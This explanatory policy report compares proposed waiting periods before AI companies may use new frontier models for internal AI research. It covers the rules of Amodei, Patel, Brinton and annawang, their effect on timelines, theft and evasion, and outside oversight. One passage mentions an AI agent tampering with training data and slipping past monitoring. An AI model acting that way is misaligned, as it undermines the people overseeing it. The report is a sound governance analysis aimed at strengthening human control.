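Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. He wants to draw a line somewhere between AI that writes routine code, which companies have used for years, and AI that builds its successor without human involvement. The wait alone would not require a company to release the model.

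Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay on staff use of new models as an experiment. The delay covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), so staff could still use a new model for safety work or mathematics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Two weeks is at least longer than the 24 hours of alignment testing that, according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic did before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely.

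Patel likes the waiting period but would also require the model to be publicly available throughout it, for at least 90 days. He would let the company take the time it needs to add safeguards before releasing it. Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. He doesn't think this rule alone would slow AI down enough.

The history of Mythos Preview shows how much these rules differ. The table assumes that its training ended on February 24, when staff started using it. The table also follows Patel in treating Fable as the public version, which came out around June 9.

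| Rule | First use for AI research | Days of waiting | What outsiders would have had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | February 24 | 0 | Nothing |
| Anthropic's 14 days | March 10 | 14 | Nothing |
| Amodei's 60 days | April 25 | 60 | Test results, and use by selected partners since April 7 |
| Amodei's 90 days | May 25 | 90 | The same |
| Brinton's rule | June 9 | 105 | A public version, on its first day |
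| Patel's amendment | September 7 | 195 | A public version for 90 days |

Anthropic would have changed its dates under these rules. Its own researchers would have been waiting for the public release, so it would have had a strong reason to finish Fable's safeguards sooner. For outsiders, this incentive is the main attraction of Patel's and Brinton's rules. Under Amodei's rule, the company could use a model it never meant to sell as soon as the wait was over.

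The last row also assumes that Patel's clock kept running after the US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. If the clock stopped, an official who blocked a product would also hold up the company's research. It is similarly unclear whether Brinton's rule would require staff to stop using a model that the company withdraws.

A waiting period helps outsiders only if somebody uses it to examine the model. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 85 days after starting work there. A similar assessment would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and 14 days would be too short even for METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring. GovAI's quarterly reports could also arrive after a 60-day wait had ended. A law could avoid this problem by extending the wait until the embedded evaluators had reported.

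The waiting period seems unlikely to slow AI progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because, during the wait, staff keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

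Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gets similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week pause before pretraining its next model would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two analyses use the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

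Amodei has written that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and all of these estimates are far shorter than that. Häggström, who wants development to stop, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level, so the waits would add up to 84 days. But even a short delay has some value for narrowing the information gap, because evaluators can examine a model before it influences the next one.

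### Misuse, theft and foreign rivals

Patel's and Brinton's rules would lead companies to release stronger models to everyone, including people who want to build weapons. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already think their newest models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that such a model is far too dangerous to build its own successor. He compares the company to someone who won't take a pit bull to the park but leaves it at home with the baby.

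He argues that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model publicly are a subset of those it must solve anyway before trusting the model with AI research. This seems right about monitoring. A system that misses a user's request for help with a pathogen could easily miss an agent tampering with training data. Researchers also told Gioino that companies often run internal models without safeguards, which lends the argument some support. But the two problems are not quite the same, because a model that obeys anyone may be fairly safe with a few hundred known employees and very dangerous with millions of strangers.

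Patel proposes getting around this by releasing a restricted version, as Anthropic did with Fable. He would even accept a public model that refuses to do frontier AI research, so that foreign companies could not use it to catch up while American ones waited. That would hurt outsiders a lot, because they could not measure the one ability the rule is meant to control. One commenter on the model-access post, who appears to work at METR, wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring it. Evaluators would need the unrestricted version as well.

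All the timing rules make theft more rewarding. A foreign company that copied the weights on the first day could use the model for research immediately, while the model's owner had to wait months. None of the rules shortens the time in which somebody could steal the weights. The security that Acharya and Delaney insist on therefore matters even more if a government adopts one of these rules.

American law can't make Chinese companies wait. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Brinton believes his rule would leave the United States ahead. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would set American companies back about four months, and the American lead is probably not many times longer than that. Patel's amendment would have held Mythos back more than three times as long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small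 would take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

A company that waits alone has the same problem with domestic rivals. Anthropic's 14-day promise doesn't stop OpenAI from using its own new models immediately. A law that covered all American companies would remove that disadvantage.

### Relabeled models and hidden use

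Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving in small steps. Suppose the law defined that as a gain of five points on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, a company could release a version four points better about every seven weeks and never have to wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has an answer to this. Her version compares each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so the second small step would count as eight points instead of four. Once any version crosses the line, the rule covers its whole family, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

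Her waiting period starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. It bars every internal use except safety testing, which makes it stricter than Amodei's and probably easier to police. Under Amodei's rule, an inspector would have to decide whether an engineer who used the new model to fix a bug was doing capability research, and sometimes a fix helps both safety and capability.

To set the start date, the company would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. If staff later changed the weights, the code would no longer match. The auditor could therefore confirm that this version existed on that date, but couldn't tell whether anyone had used it before then or whether the company had registered every version. To check those things, someone would need to compare complete logs of the models' activity with records of the company's chip use.

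In emergencies, the auditor could let a company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. She also considered stopping the company from training the next version during the wait, but decided against it, partly because companies would then set aside fewer versions for testing.

Brinton's rule is the simplest to describe, but outsiders can see only which models are on sale, not which ones a company's staff use. The law would also have to define a public release, or a company could offer a model at $10,000 per million tokens, more than a thousand times Fable's input price, and claim that it was available to everyone.

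### Who benefits without technical staff?

The proposals differ a lot in how much they would help someone like a bishop or a small country's minister, who has no use for a hash and may get little from a long technical report.

| Proposal | Who learns what | How soon | Main cost | Use to a church or small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models | Regulators get details, and the public gets a summary | Every 90 days, or after a significant change | Setting up the process, and some exposure of secrets | Fair, if the summary is in plain language |
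| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators see records and talk to staff, and the public reads their findings | Continuously, with reports every quarter | Scarce experts | Good, if it trusts the evaluators |
| Access for researchers | Chosen groups learn what a model can do | Ideally when staff do | Computing power, and some risk of leaks | Indirect |
| Government access | Officials of one country learn about abilities and dangers | Possibly from the first day of internal use | More secrets to guard, and more power for officials | Little, unless that government shares |
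| Amodei's wait | Nobody automatically, but evaluators gain time | 60 to 90 days before research use | About four months of progress for 60 days | Little by itself |
| Patel's amendment | Anyone can try the model | At least 90 days before research use | The longest delay, and misuse | Good for judging abilities |
| Brinton's rule | Anyone can try the model | By the first day of research use | Delay, and misuse | Good for judging abilities |

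Public release helps outside institutions because they can examine a model without special permission or a confidential briefing. A civil servant can try it on the ministry's own work, and local journalists and universities can test it in their own language. Patel expects his amendment to alert the public and governments. But casual users can easily misjudge a model, and they learn nothing about what happens inside the company.

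Small states and churches could share experts instead of each hiring their own. If forty states each contributed $250,000 a year, they could fund a body with the same $10 million annual budget as CAISI. A few churches could share two or three advisers for much less. The experts could read the companies' reports, ask evaluators questions and explain the answers in plain language.

Getting access would be harder than raising the money. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI that serves every member state, but the panel assesses existing research and has no right to examine internal models. A company has little reason to give access to a body whose members are small customers and can't regulate it. Those members may have the best chance of getting information through countries that can regulate the company. If Congress adopted Amodei's plan to license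 outside testers, for example, it could also require the testers to brief a shared international body.

Cotra's objection to verdicts without evidence would apply especially strongly to such a body. If forty governments rely on the same experts, one misjudgment misleads all of them, and none has the staff to notice. The body would have to publish its evidence where it could, along with any disagreement among its experts. A church might also want its own adviser, since a body set up to study catastrophic risks may not be interested in questions about work, family or the nature of AI models.

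Britain has proposed an international agreement that could help narrow the gap. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

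Those disclosure terms are narrower than the list by Charnock and colleagues. A government that hears about risks and incidents may still not know how much of a company's research is done by AI, or how often a person checks that work. The G20 includes the United States and China, the governments with the most power over frontier companies. Most small states and the Holy See are not members in their own right, so they would benefit only if the disclosures were public or went to a body they could consult.

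The compact also lacks legal force for now. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Voluntary international promises are hard to enforce. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, critics accused it of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.
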